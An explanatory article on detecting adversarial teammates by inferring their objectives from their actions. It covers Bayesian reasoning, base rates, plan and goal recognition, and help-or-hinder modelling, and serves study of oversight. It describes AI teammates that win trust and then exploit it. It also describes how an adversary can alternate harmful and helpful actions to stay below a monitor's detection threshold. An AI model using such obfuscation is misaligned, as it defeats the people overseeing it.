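# Inferring from a teammate's behaviour whether it works against its team

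## What it means to work against a team, and how actions become evidence

Inferring a teammate's objective means working out from its actions which goal it pursues, and in particular whether that goal opposes the team's. The teammate may be a person, a robot or a program. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on the general problem for decades. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces its early history to dialogue systems, which had to recognise what a user intended, and to chess programs, which could get better results by exploiting a particular opponent's limitations than by playing cautiously. Later applications range from tutoring software to network intrusion detection.

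Members of a team, unlike opponents in chess, are supposed to want the same thing, so an observer who suspects one of them has to infer its aims from its behaviour, much of which may be helpful. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) uses recordings of mixed teams of people and AI answering trivia questions, in which the AI member behaved helpfully, gained trust and then exploited it. The researchers asked a large language model to judge, from one, five or ten rounds of play, whether the AI was adversarial. They gave the model the chat logs and the record of whom the team had chosen and trusted, but withheld the questions and the correct answers, so it could not check whether the AI had been right.

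### Why the objective defines the adversary

An adversarial teammate is a member that does better at its own objective when the team does worse. Skill doesn't matter to this definition. A saboteur whose clumsiness makes most of its schemes fail is still an adversary, while a loyal forklift driver who keeps dropping pallets is not, even though the driver does the team considerable harm.

Work on ad hoc teamwork, the problem of training an agent to cooperate with partners it has never met, shows why the line is drawn at the objective. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) trains such an agent by generating a succession of teammates with whom it copes badly. Teammates that ruin the task for everybody would easily meet that requirement, so to rule them out, *ROTATE* defines sabotage in terms of the objective on which a teammate trains. An objective incentivises sabotage if a teammate can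 score higher on it by becoming incompetent in situations it reaches with its partner, where incompetence means that even the best possible partner could achieve little from there on.

Their example is a robot chef in a kitchen one corridor wide. The robot cooks well, but if a partner comes too close it stops for the rest of the episode, blocking the kitchen so that nobody can finish a dish. It may have learned to stop because its objective put safety first, or equally because its objective rewarded failure with this particular partner. The two robots would behave identically, so anyone who defines sabotage by behaviour has to call both saboteurs or neither.

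Poor results with one partner are even weaker evidence that a teammate is working against its team. In another of their examples, two agents each fetch one of two objects and succeed only if they fetch different ones. A teammate that always takes the first object fails every time with a partner who does the same, but succeeds every time with a partner who takes the second.

Still, different objectives often do lead to different conduct. Wang and colleagues also built a five-step game in which two players earn a point when both choose the same one of two ordinary moves, while a third move, sabotage, costs a point and ends the game. They trained one teammate only to widen the gap between what its ideal partner would earn with it and what its actual partner earned. That teammate chose sabotage with near certainty in over a third of the 341 positions from which play could continue. A teammate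 whose objective also rewarded staying competent in the positions it met during training almost never chose it. When different objectives lead to different conduct, an observer can learn something about a teammate's objective by watching how it acts.

### States, actions and the aisle

A state is the situation at one moment, and an action is what a member does in it. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward is a number that scores what happens at a step, and the return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions. In the standard formalism for teams, which Wang and colleagues use, all members receive the same reward. An adversarial teammate is a member for whom that assumption is false. The observer knows the team's reward and has the trajectory, but does not know which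 reward the teammate is pursuing.

Suppose two members of a team carry stock through a warehouse. At each step, the teammate being observed either clears an aisle or blocks it, and clearing is worth 1 more to the team than blocking. The observer's hypothesis set, the list of objectives it considers possible, has two entries. A cooperative teammate values clearing at 1 more than blocking, as the team does, and a hostile one values it at 1 less. In this example, the choice at one step doesn't affect later steps. In real tasks it usually does, and the value of an action then includes everything it leads to later.

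### How an objective makes some actions more probable

If agents never erred, a single blocked aisle would settle the question. They do err, so the observer needs a rationality model: an assumption about how an agent with a given objective chooses its actions. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which *Human irrationality* (2021) describes as the most popular stochastic model in reward inference, the recovery of an agent's reward from its behaviour. Under this model the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

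P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the value to the agent of taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ available to it. The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. The agent chooses at random when β is zero and always chooses the best action in the limit as β grows. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) includes a one-step version with the immediate reward in place of Q, which is the version that fits the aisle example. The formula also appears with a minus sign, as in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), where Q measures the cost of reaching a goal.

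With β = 2, a cooperative teammate clears an aisle with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88, and blocks it by mistake with probability 0.12, or about one time in eight. These probabilities are reversed for a hostile teammate, which therefore still clears about one aisle in eight.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) collects several arguments for the model. One derives it as the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes the least beyond certain constraints from observed behaviour. Another starts from agents that must spend energy to find out which choice is best. The paper also describes the model's limits. Random-utility models, which are common in marketing research, explain noisy choice just as plausibly. In these models, the agent chooses the option it values most, but random disturbances have shifted its values. The paper argues that inferring human values accurately will require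 richer models of bounded rationality than either of these.

Boltzmann errors are failures to act on values the agent has. A newcomer who has not yet learned that clearing helps makes a different kind of mistake, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* models it separately, with an estimate of the reward that may start out wrong and converges to the truth. The distinction matters when judging whether an agent is working against its team, because an honest novice can block many aisles. The choice of β also matters, because an observer who sets it wrongly will misjudge how much evidence each blocked aisle provides.

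### Turning actions into odds

Bayes' rule links the probability of an action under each hypothesis to the probability of each hypothesis given the action. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability of hostility divided by the probability of cooperation:

odds after the action = odds before × P(action | hostile) / P(action | cooperative)

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Arbital's online explanation, *Bayes' rule*, describes log-odds as a line, infinite in both directions, on which evidence of a given strength always moves belief by the same distance. That distance is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the action is under one hypothesis than under the other. For a blocked aisle it is ln(0.88 / 0.12) = 2, and for a cleared one it is −2. Each block therefore multiplies the odds of hostility by about 7.4, and each clearing divides them by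 the same amount. In this example the step size equals β, so an observer who thought the teammate less reliable, with β = 1, would add only 1 to the log-odds for each block.

The change in the odds therefore depends only on the number of blocks minus the number of clearings. Three blocks in three steps change the odds exactly as much as 13 blocks and 10 clearings in 23 steps. But the longer record should make an observer doubt both hypotheses, because a hostile teammate would block about 20 times in 23 steps and a cooperative one about 3 times. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses under consideration, so it can assign one a high probability even when none fits well.

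The same procedure also works for larger problems. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, the observer multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the Boltzmann probability of every action. It infers the agent's beliefs along with its goal, since an agent may block an aisle because it wrongly believes that nobody needs it. Albrecht and Stone describe a broader family of methods, type-based reasoning, in which each hypothesis completely specifies how the agent behaves. If the list of hypotheses includes the true type or a similar one, the observer can often settle on it after a few actions. Hypotheses can also describe something other than objectives. The agent in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) keeps a running estimate of which skill its partner is using, based on the partner's recent actions. This helps two agents coordinate,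 but it does not show whether the partner is loyal, since a loyal and a hostile teammate may both be fetching a crate.

Some actions tell the observer more than others, so it is useful to have an average. Evidence per step is the average log-likelihood ratio that one more action adds in favour of the true hypothesis. Statisticians call it the Kullback-Leibler divergence. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, Kullback and Leibler introduced it for the problem of discriminating between statistical populations. If p gives the probabilities of the actions under the true hypothesis and q those under the rival, the formula is:

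evidence per step = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a) / q(a))

In the aisle example, this average is 0.88 × 2 − 0.12 × 2, or about 1.52. Each step moves the total up or down by 2, and even a hostile teammate sometimes clears several aisles in a row. The number of steps needed to reach a verdict depends on this average and on the risk of error the observer will accept. For the robot chef, the average is zero because its two possible objectives give every action the same probability, so no amount of watching can tell them apart.

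In most tasks the evidence also arrives unevenly. The agents in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) walked to one of several destinations by nearly the shortest route. One observer, which used a Boltzmann likelihood that matched this way of moving, identified the right destination in 34.8% of test cases after half of the trajectory and in 67.7% after nine-tenths, presumably because many early steps lie on the way to several destinations. Few observers of real teammates can count on having a rationality model this accurate.

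### Base rates

Bayes' rule starts from a prior, the probability of hostility before the observer has seen anything. If one teammate in a hundred is hostile, the prior log-odds are ln(1/99), or about −4.6. Observing three more blocks than clearings adds 6, which brings the log-odds to about 1.4 and the probability of hostility to about 80%.

A hostile teammate is some 400 times as likely as a cooperative one to block three aisles in a row, but cooperative teammates are so much more numerous that their rare runs of error still make up a sizeable share of the suspicious records. Among 10,000 teammates, 100 are hostile, and about 68 of those will block the first three aisles. Of the 9,900 cooperative ones, only about 17 will do so by mistake. An observer who accuses everyone with three straight blocks therefore makes about 85 accusations, and one in five of them is a false attribution, the verdict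 that a teammate is adversarial when it is not.

The table gives the probability of hostility, with β = 2, for different priors.

| Surplus of blocks over clearings | Prior 50% | Prior 10% | Prior 1% | Prior 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 45% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 98% | 86% | 36% | 5% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 98% | 80% | 29% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% | 75% |

The prior must come from something other than the actions being judged. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* based it on how often the same agent had visited each destination before. Similar records of treachery will often be missing, and an observer who assumes even odds will accuse many honest teammates. More observation can outweigh a bad prior, but not always soon enough. Albrecht and Stone cite experiments in which prior beliefs had a significant long-term effect on an agent's performance.

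### What the teammate knows about the observer

So far we have assumed that the teammate takes no notice of anyone watching. *A Simplistic Approach to Keyhole Plan Recognition* (Waern and Stenborg, 1995) calls this keyhole recognition, in which the agent is unaware of the observer or indifferent to it. In intended recognition the agent helps the observer, for example by choosing actions that make its plan easier to identify. In obstructed recognition the agent knows about the observer and acts to hinder recognition. Pereira's thesis, *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020), uses the same division and restricts its own methods to the keyhole case. That restriction is typical. Waern and Stenborg reported that researchers generally thought obstructed recognition offered too little information to be worth attempting, and more than twenty years later Albrecht and Stone found that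 the vast majority of methods assumed an unaware agent.

A teammate's loyalty is separate from its awareness of the observer. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior* deals with adversaries who take no account of the observer. The hostile teammate in the aisle example is one of these.

An adversary that does take account of the observer can hide its actions. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* (Geib and Goldman, 2001) considers a hacker whose steps are only partly visible. The method infers the hidden steps from what the observer does see. If the observer sees a break-in and later finds that the event logs are gone, the method concludes that someone scanned the system beforehand and erased the traces afterwards, even though no sensor reported either step. Both thieves and vandals would do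 these things, so the method leaves theft and vandalism equally likely.

The adversary can also act in full view and choose actions that mislead. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) formalizes this as goal obfuscation, in which an agent follows a plan that leaves the observer with at least k possible goals, the true one and decoys. A legible plan, the helpful counterpart, leaves at most j. In the warehouse, a hostile teammate that alternates between blocking and clearing aisles can keep the log-odds close to −4.6 indefinitely. It blocks half of all the aisles, about four times the honest rate, but the observer never detects it because the hostile hypothesis describes an adversary that makes no effort to hide.

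Researchers have taken three approaches to detecting a teammate that works against its team. In the first, the observer lists the goals the teammate might have, including hostile ones, and works out which best explains its actions. In the second, a conformity test, the observer checks only whether the actions fit what an honest teammate would do, without specifying any other goal. In the third, honest members change how they act so that their goal becomes clear early and their behaviour is harder to confuse with an adversary's.

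## Inferring the objective: recognising goals and plans from actions

Inferring a teammate's goal is useful because the goal explains what the teammate has done and predicts what it will do next. Suppose a warehouse worker fetches a ladder, unlocks a side door and walks towards the fuse box. Each action has innocent uses, but the aim of cutting the power would explain all three. An observer who infers that aim can get to the fuse box first, whereas one who knows only that the worker is behaving oddly would not know what to protect. Knowing the goal also helps the observer predict behaviour in new situations. For example, if someone has locked the fuse box, the observer can expect the worker to look for the main switch, even though the worker has never done so before.

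### From plan libraries to planners

Plan recognition is the task of inferring an agent's plan from its actions. It is called goal recognition when only the goal matters. Most early systems relied on a plan library, a hand-written collection of the ways to achieve each goal. Recognition then resembles parsing a sentence, because the observer looks for the goal whose plans could have produced the observed actions.

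*The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (Huber, Durfee and Wellman, 2013; first presented in 1994) describes how an agent can use written plans to work out what a teammate is doing when talking is impractical. In its example, two agents on a military reconnaissance task take turns advancing and keeping watch from cover. The method converts the plans into a belief network, a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities. One variable represents the goal, and others represent the actions and the circumstances in which the plan applies. An agent that sees its partner heading for a grove of trees can then predict that the partner is about to hide there. The plans contain no probabilities, so the designer has to estimate them or treat the alternatives as equally likely.

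Huber and colleagues assumed that team members have similar design or training and so know much the same plans. That is reasonable for loyal teammates, but a saboteur's plans won't be among these shared plans, so somebody has to think of them in advance and write them down.

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the plan library with a description of what each available action requires, changes and costs. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a given goal, then constructs plans as the observer needs them. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016), a companion paper written in 2009, showed how to translate plan libraries into such descriptions, so the new formulation covers the library-based one.

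Using a planner also works better than using a plan library when an agent wants two things at once, such as delivering crates and cutting the power. The observer can treat "crates delivered and power off" as one more goal, whereas it is often unclear how to combine a library's separate plans for each. The observer still has to list the possible goals, including the harmful ones, but no longer has to foresee how a saboteur would pursue them.

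### Comparing the cost of two plans

Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), define a recognition problem by four things:

- a planning domain, which gives the facts that hold at the start and the actions available;
- a set of possible goals, each of them a set of facts to bring about;
- the sequence of observed actions, O;
- a prior probability for each goal.

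The observer may have missed some actions, so a plan complies with the observed sequence O if it contains all the observed actions in the same order, whatever else it contains.

The 2009 version kept only the goals for which some optimal plan matched the observations, so one detour could eliminate the true goal. The 2010 paper illustrates this with an agent that wanders a little while crossing a grid to one of six destinations. Its path doesn't fit a shortest route to any of them, so the earlier method would have rejected all six.

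The later version ranks the goals instead. For each goal G, the planner finds the cost of the cheapest plan that complies with O and the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between them determines the likelihood:

Δ(G) = cost(G, complying with O) − cost(G, not complying with O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ(G)))

Here β is the rationality parameter, as in the aisle example. Δ is positive if reaching the goal has a higher cost with the observed actions than while avoiding them, and the observations then count against that goal. If Δ is negative, they count in its favour. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the priors.

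An ordinary planner does not take observations as input, so Ramírez and Geffner add a marker to the domain for each observed action. A marker becomes true only when the agent has performed the observed actions in order up to that point. A plan that reaches the goal complies with O only if the last marker is true at the end. The planner therefore runs twice for each goal, once for each value of the last marker.

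### A packing station and a fuse box

Suppose the teammate starts in the south-west corner of an open warehouse floor and can move one square north, south, east or west at a cost of 1. The useful goal is the packing station, three squares east and three squares north of the start. The harmful goal is the fuse box, three squares east of the start. With β = 1, the costs and likelihoods are as follows.

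| Observed moves | Goal | Cheapest plan with them | Cheapest plan without them | Δ | P(O given goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | Packing station | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| East | Fuse box | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.88 |
| East, north | Packing station | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| East, north | Fuse box | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.12 |
| East, east, east | Packing station | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| East, east, east | Fuse box | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.88 |

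The first step east lies on a shortest route to both places, but it is 1.76 times as likely (0.88 / 0.50) if the teammate is heading for the fuse box. A saboteur who goes any other way has to make a detour, whereas an honest teammate could just as well have started north. If one teammate in a hundred is a saboteur, the step raises the probability of sabotage from 1% to 1.7%. A turn north on the next move lowers it to 0.2%.

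If the teammate keeps going east, its third step takes it to the fuse box, and the probability of sabotage is still 1.7%. This looks wrong, because only one of the 20 shortest routes to the packing station begins with three steps east, so an honest teammate choosing among them at random would rarely be there. But the formula compares only the single best plan on each side and ignores how many equally good plans there are. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observations, their formula gives the observations a probability of one in two instead of one in four. They defend it as an approximation that works when good plans are much more probable than bad ones and either each side has a single best plan or one side's best plans are better than the other's.

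### How well the comparison works

One of their tests is close to adversary detection. They adapted Geib and Goldman's library of network attacks, in which a hacker may want to break in, vandalise servers, steal information or some combination of these, with 15 possible goals on average. When the observer saw only a tenth of the hacker's actions, the true goal always ranked as most likely, though an average of 1.8 goals tied for first place. When the observer saw half the actions, only the true goal ranked first. However, the actions came from computed plans, so the hacker pursued its goals efficiently and did not try to mislead anyone.

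The quality of the planner also matters. In another test, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When all the agent's actions were visible, an optimal planner always put the true word among the most likely. A greedy planner, which stopped at the first plan it found, did so only 73% of the time.

People's goals are harder to recognise than those of automated planners. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (Wilken, Cohausz et al., 2023) constructs an example in which the resident of a smart flat drinks two beers in front of the television and then walks to the toilet. Four steps into the walk, a planning-based method gave the toilet and the shower a probability of 0.495 each. It favoured the toilet only at the fifth step, when the resident reached it. The beers made no difference because using the toilet doesn't require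 drinking beer. Likewise, if a teammate could cut the power without a wiring diagram, seeing it study one would not raise the probability the method gives to that goal. Wilken and colleagues added a statistical model that learned from past behaviour which circumstances tend to precede which goals. The combined method recognised goals earlier than planning alone.

Repeated planning is also slow. If the observer updates its conclusion after every action, 15 goals and 20 actions require solving 600 planning problems. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) avoids most of this work by using landmarks, which are facts that must hold at some point in every plan for a goal. For example, to put block A on block B, an agent must at some point be holding A while B is clear. The observer computes the landmarks once, then checks how many of each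 goal's landmarks the agent has achieved, giving more weight to those that few other goals share. In the paper's experiments, this method was substantially faster than running planners, with comparable and often higher accuracy.

### When actions have uncertain effects

The comparison of plan costs assumes that every action has a known result. A Markov decision process drops that assumption: an action leads to each possible next state with some probability. Ramírez and Geffner (2011), in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, describe how Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had recognised goals in this setting, an approach known as inverse planning. For each goal G, the observer first computes V(s), the expected cost of reaching G from state s. The expected cost of taking action a first is then:

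Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The Boltzmann formula, with the minus sign it takes when Q is a cost, gives the probability of each observed action, and the observer multiplies these together. The chances of the environment, such as a wheel slipping on a wet floor, are the same under every goal and cancel out.

This method judges every step separately, which gives a different result for the teammate at the fuse box. If the teammate was going to the packing station, it could have turned north at any square along the south wall at no extra cost, so each further step east counts as new evidence. With β = 1 again, the three steps together favour the fuse box by a factor of about 5, compared with 1.76 before, and the probability of sabotage rises from 1% to 4.8%. The observer needs the expected cost from every state to every goal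 and, in the original version, a trajectory with no gaps.

Ramírez and Geffner extended the method to agents that cannot see everything themselves. In one example, an agent opens drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. The most likely explanation is that it is looking for item A and has gone back to check, because A is probably in drawer 1 and the agent overlooks an item in an open drawer one time in five. The method raises the probability of that goal from 0.40 to 0.53. In a simulated kitchen with five possible dishes, it ranked the true dish as most likely in 73% of cases when the observer saw 30% of the actions, and in 95% when the observer saw 70%. These figures depend on the observer having the same model of the world as the agent, apart from the goal. Ramírez and Geffner left mismatched models for future work.

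### Learning a policy for each goal

An observer can learn how agents pursue each goal instead of planning. GRAQL (Goal Recognition as Q-Learning) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to estimate the value of each action for each goal. It then compares the observed actions with the policy those values imply. This method needs no hand-written description of the actions, but the program learns how to reach the goal well, and a real teammate may pursue it differently.

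GRAIL (Goal Recognition Alignment through Imitation Learning; Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns a policy for each goal from recordings of agents pursuing it. The simplest of its three versions, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to reproduce the recorded action in each state. The other two, GAIL and AIRL, train a policy until a second program can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the recordings, and AIRL also learns a reward that explains the recorded behaviour. To recognise a goal, GRAIL compares the observed actions with those each policy would have chosen and picks the goal whose policy gives the smallest average squared difference.

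The advantage is clearest when an agent has a habit. In one test, an agent could reach either of two places by several equally short routes but always took the same one to each. All three versions of GRAIL identified the destination perfectly from the first 20–40% of the route. GRAQL's F1 score, which reflects both missed and mistaken identifications, was between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect. In the warehouse, an honest teammate might always walk along the south wall before turning north. This would look suspicious to an observer who assumes it chooses among the shortest routes at random, but not to one who has learned its habit.

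The next table gives average F1 scores in a small grid world with 30% of the trajectory visible. Elhadad and colleagues produced inefficient behaviour by inserting pointless turns before each move.

| Behaviour | Possible goals | GRAQL | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, GAIL | GRAIL, AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Inefficient | 6 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
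| Optimal | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Optimal | 6 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Imitation helps most when behaviour is inefficient and there are many possible goals, while GRAQL does better when agents are efficient and there are only two goals. The tests were small, with seven recordings per goal for training and three for testing, and both sets contained the same artificial quirk.

Cloning also trained quickly, taking about 5 seconds per goal compared with roughly 300 for GRAQL. For detecting an adversary, getting the demonstrations is the harder problem, because a team may have thousands of trajectories of members doing their jobs and none of a member committing sabotage. GRAIL needs demonstrations, whereas a planner can work out how somebody would reach the fuse box without a recording of anyone doing it. Like the planning methods, GRAIL also chooses only among the goals it has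 been given.

### Several agents at once

One team member's goal may make sense only in combination with another's actions. For example, one worker may prop open a door so that a second can carry a crate through it. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition*, describe two drones flying towards adjacent buildings. The drones may be surveying the area together, running separate errands or coordinating an attack. The observer therefore has to infer who is working with whom as well as what each group wants.

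The number of possibilities grows quickly with the number of agents. There are 15 ways to divide four agents into groups and 115,975 ways to divide ten, and for each division the observer must consider every combination of goals. Thomas and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues that multi-agent plan recognition is NP-complete when the number of agents can vary, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time as the problem grows.

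Their own method, MAGR-BB, reduces the work by scoring each group separately. They tested it on four simulated agents that build towers of blocks in two pairs, each pair with its own seven blocks. A goal is an ordered stack of two, three or four blocks, which gives 42 + 210 + 840 = 1,092 possible goals per pair. There are three ways to pair the agents and two ways to assign the pairs to the workspaces, so the number of complete hypotheses at each step is:

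6 × 1,092² = 7,154,784

MAGR-BB uses one neural network in place of a separate policy for each goal. Given the current state, a candidate group and a candidate goal, the network outputs the probability of each action an agent might take if it belonged to that group and shared that goal. It also accounts for what the agent's supposed partner did at the same step. The observer scores each combination of group and goal by summing the log-probabilities of the actions the agents took. The score of a complete hypothesis is the sum of its two groups' scores, so the observer needs at most 6 × 2 × 1,092 = 13,104 group scores at each step, from which it could score all seven million hypotheses.

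The observer can avoid assembling most complete hypotheses by using branch and bound, a search that skips any set of options whose best member is not good enough. For each way of dividing the agents into groups, MAGR-BB adds up the best score available to each group. If the total is no higher than the score of the tenth-best complete hypothesis found so far, no hypothesis using that division can enter the top ten. Each new action adds the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so scores cannot rise as more actions arrive. An old upper limit therefore remains valid, and the observer can often reject a division without updating its scores. Within the remaining divisions, MAGR-BB sorts each group's goals by score and combines them from the highest down until no better total is possible.

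In the tests, MAGR-BB and an exhaustive search agreed on the best hypothesis at every step. Both always identified the right groups and goals by the end, even when the simulation replaced the agents' actions with random ones in 20% of steps. At the last step, MAGR-BB assembled 10 complete hypotheses, compared with all 7,154,784 for the exhaustive search. Its total running time was shorter by a factor of only 2.91 at low noise and 2.43 at the highest noise level, because the network still calculated between half and three-fifths of the group scores.

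The observer identified the pairs after 1.6 steps on average, but without noise it needed 6.4 steps out of 7 to identify their goals as well, which would leave little time to stop anyone. Thomas and colleagues ran only five trajectories at each noise level and describe the results as evidence about this one benchmark.

The separate scores rest on a condition that Thomas and colleagues call non-competitive: a group's score may depend on its own members and goal, but not on the goals of other groups. A saboteur violates this condition. Suppose three agents are building a tower and a fourth wants to stop them. Taking block A away helps the fourth agent only if the others need it, so the probability of that action depends on what they are trying to build. A score that cannot include the builders' goal cannot represent this dependence. If the score did include their goal, the totals would no longer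 separate by group, and the guarantee behind the pruning would fail.

The observer could instead list fixed harmful goals, such as keeping A off the tower. But the groups' scores would still be independent, so the best hypothesis might be that the fourth agent is guarding block A against three agents who have no use for it. The benchmark could not have exposed this problem, because each pair had its own blocks and no hypothesis allowed an agent to act alone. To recognise opposition as such, an observer needs a model in which one agent's reward can depend on whether another agent succeeds.

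## Inferring the objective: judging whether an agent helps or hinders

Inverse planning can represent one agent's attitude towards another as a number: the weight that the other's reward carries in the agent's own. A helper has a positive weight, so it gains when the other succeeds. A hinderer has a negative weight and gains when the other fails, and an indifferent agent has a weight of zero. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, define the reward of an agent A that helps or hinders an agent B as follows, with w for the weight:

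R_A = w · E[R_B] − cost

E[R_B] is the reward A expects B to get, and the cost is the effort of A's action. The sign of w determines whether A wants to help or hinder B, and its size determines how much effort A will make to do so.

With this formula, the observer no longer has to list harmful goals one by one. Taking a block away, shutting a door and standing in a corridor can all hinder B, and a planner can work out which hurts B most in a given situation. But the weight is on one agent's reward, so a guard who keeps a saboteur away from the fuse box has a negative weight on the saboteur's reward while serving the team. A negative weight counts against a teammate only if B is pursuing the team objective, as it is in the examples below.

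### From a weight to a verdict

Suppose a pallet lies where two aisles meet and half-blocks both. B wants to go down the north aisle and gains 2 if it gets through. A can push the pallet north, which blocks the north aisle and clears the south one, or push it south, which does the reverse. A loses 0.5 if it pushes the pallet either way. If A leaves the pallet alone, it loses nothing and B gets through half the time.

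The observer plans for B first. B can expect 0 if the pallet goes north, 2 if it goes south and 1 if it stays. The observer then puts these figures into A's reward and plans for A, so that one planning problem sits inside another. For a hinderer with w = −1, pushing the pallet north is worth −0.5, leaving it is worth −1 and pushing it south is worth −2.5. The Boltzmann formula turns these values into probabilities. With β = 2, the value that Ullman and colleagues used, they are:

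| A's action | Helper (w = 1) | Indifferent (w = 0) | Hinderer (w = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push north, blocking B | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Leave the pallet | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Push south, clearing B's way | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Suppose 90% of teammates are helpers, 9% are indifferent and 1% are hinderers. If A pushes the pallet north, the probability that it is a hinderer rises from 1% to 19%, but the most likely explanation, at 50%, is that A is indifferent to B. If A does the same at a second junction and a third, the probability that it is a hinderer rises to 55% and then 81%. An observer who considered only helpers and hinderers would have reached 38% after the first push, because it could not have attributed the push to indifference. Helpers and hinderers are equally likely to leave the pallet alone, so that action doesn't help distinguish them.

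The observer may not know where B is going, and if B wants the south aisle, pushing the pallet north helps it. The observer therefore considers every combination of a weight and a goal for B:

P(w, G | actions) ∝ P(actions | w, G) · P(w) · P(G)

G is B's goal, and the actions are those of both agents. Summing the results over B's possible goals gives the posterior probability of each weight. B's movements matter because A's push looks like help if B has been walking towards the south aisle.

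Ullman and colleagues also allowed A to want an object for itself, and they averaged over several values of the weight because an observer rarely knows how much A cares. They modelled only the first level of nesting, which leaves out the deeper recursive reasoning of a deceiver.

### Planning compared with surface cues

To find out whether people judge in this way, the researchers showed 20 adults short videos of two agents in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted to reach one of these, and about 40% of its moves failed. The large agent could push the small one around and, in half of the 24 scenarios, could also push a boulder. The researchers stopped each video three times before the end and once at the end. At each stop, viewers chose whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, was helping the small agent, or was hindering it.

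The alternative model used ten surface cues, such as how far the large agent had just moved and how close it was to the small one, and did no planning. A regression weighted the cues to best match the viewers' average answers. The table gives each model's correlation with those answers.

| Judgement | Inverse planning | Surface cues |
|---|---|---|
| All four goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
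| Wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Helping versus hindering | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| All four goals, after the full video | 0.97 | 0.77 |

Cues are good enough for telling which object an agent wants and whether the large agent is concerned with the small one at all. On the second distinction, the cue model and the planning model both reached 0.84. Cues are much worse for telling whether that concern is friendly. In one video, the large agent walks over both the flower and the tree and then steps into the small agent's path. For viewers and the planning model, that one step was strong evidence of hindering, but eight frames later the cue model still could not distinguish hindering from helping.

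The cue model also failed to carry over to new situations. When the researchers fitted it to videos without a boulder and tested it on videos with one, the correlation fell to 0.42. The reverse test gave a correlation of 0.36. The planning model's designers also tuned it somewhat, choosing the range of reward sizes to suit the videos.

Viewers sometimes inferred helping where the planning model did not. In one video, the small agent has almost reached the flower when the large agent approaches, pushes the small agent one step closer and walks away. Viewers took the push as strong evidence of helping. It was not strong evidence under the model, because the small agent would probably have reached the flower anyway and a helper could have saved itself the effort. A hostile teammate might win people's trust with small favours like this.

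Even after the full videos, hindering could be hard to tell from self-interest. In the one scenario where viewers and the planning model still disagreed, both were close to undecided about whether the large agent was hindering or just wanted the flower. The correlations measure how closely the model matches viewers, so they don't show how often either would be right about a real agent.

### When a helper is misinformed

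The viewers knew that both agents had complete knowledge of the maze. A real teammate may be wrong about where things are or what others want, and may then do harm while trying to help. Bayesian theory of mind deals with this by inferring an agent's beliefs together with its goals.

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) illustrate the method with a student looking for lunch. From his office he can see a Korean food truck, but he walks past it to look behind a building. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Observers judge that he wanted Mexican food most and expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck is not on campus. A method that considers only the trucks present as possible goals could not reach this conclusion.

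For a single action, their formula is:

P(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) · P(B₁ | P, B₀) · P(P | S) · P(B₀, D, S)

S is the situation, P is what the agent perceives in it, and D is what the agent wants. B₀ and B₁ are its beliefs before and after looking, and B stands for both. Read backwards, the right-hand side describes an agent that starts with some beliefs and desires, sees whatever is in its line of sight, updates its beliefs, and then chooses an action that makes sense given its new beliefs.

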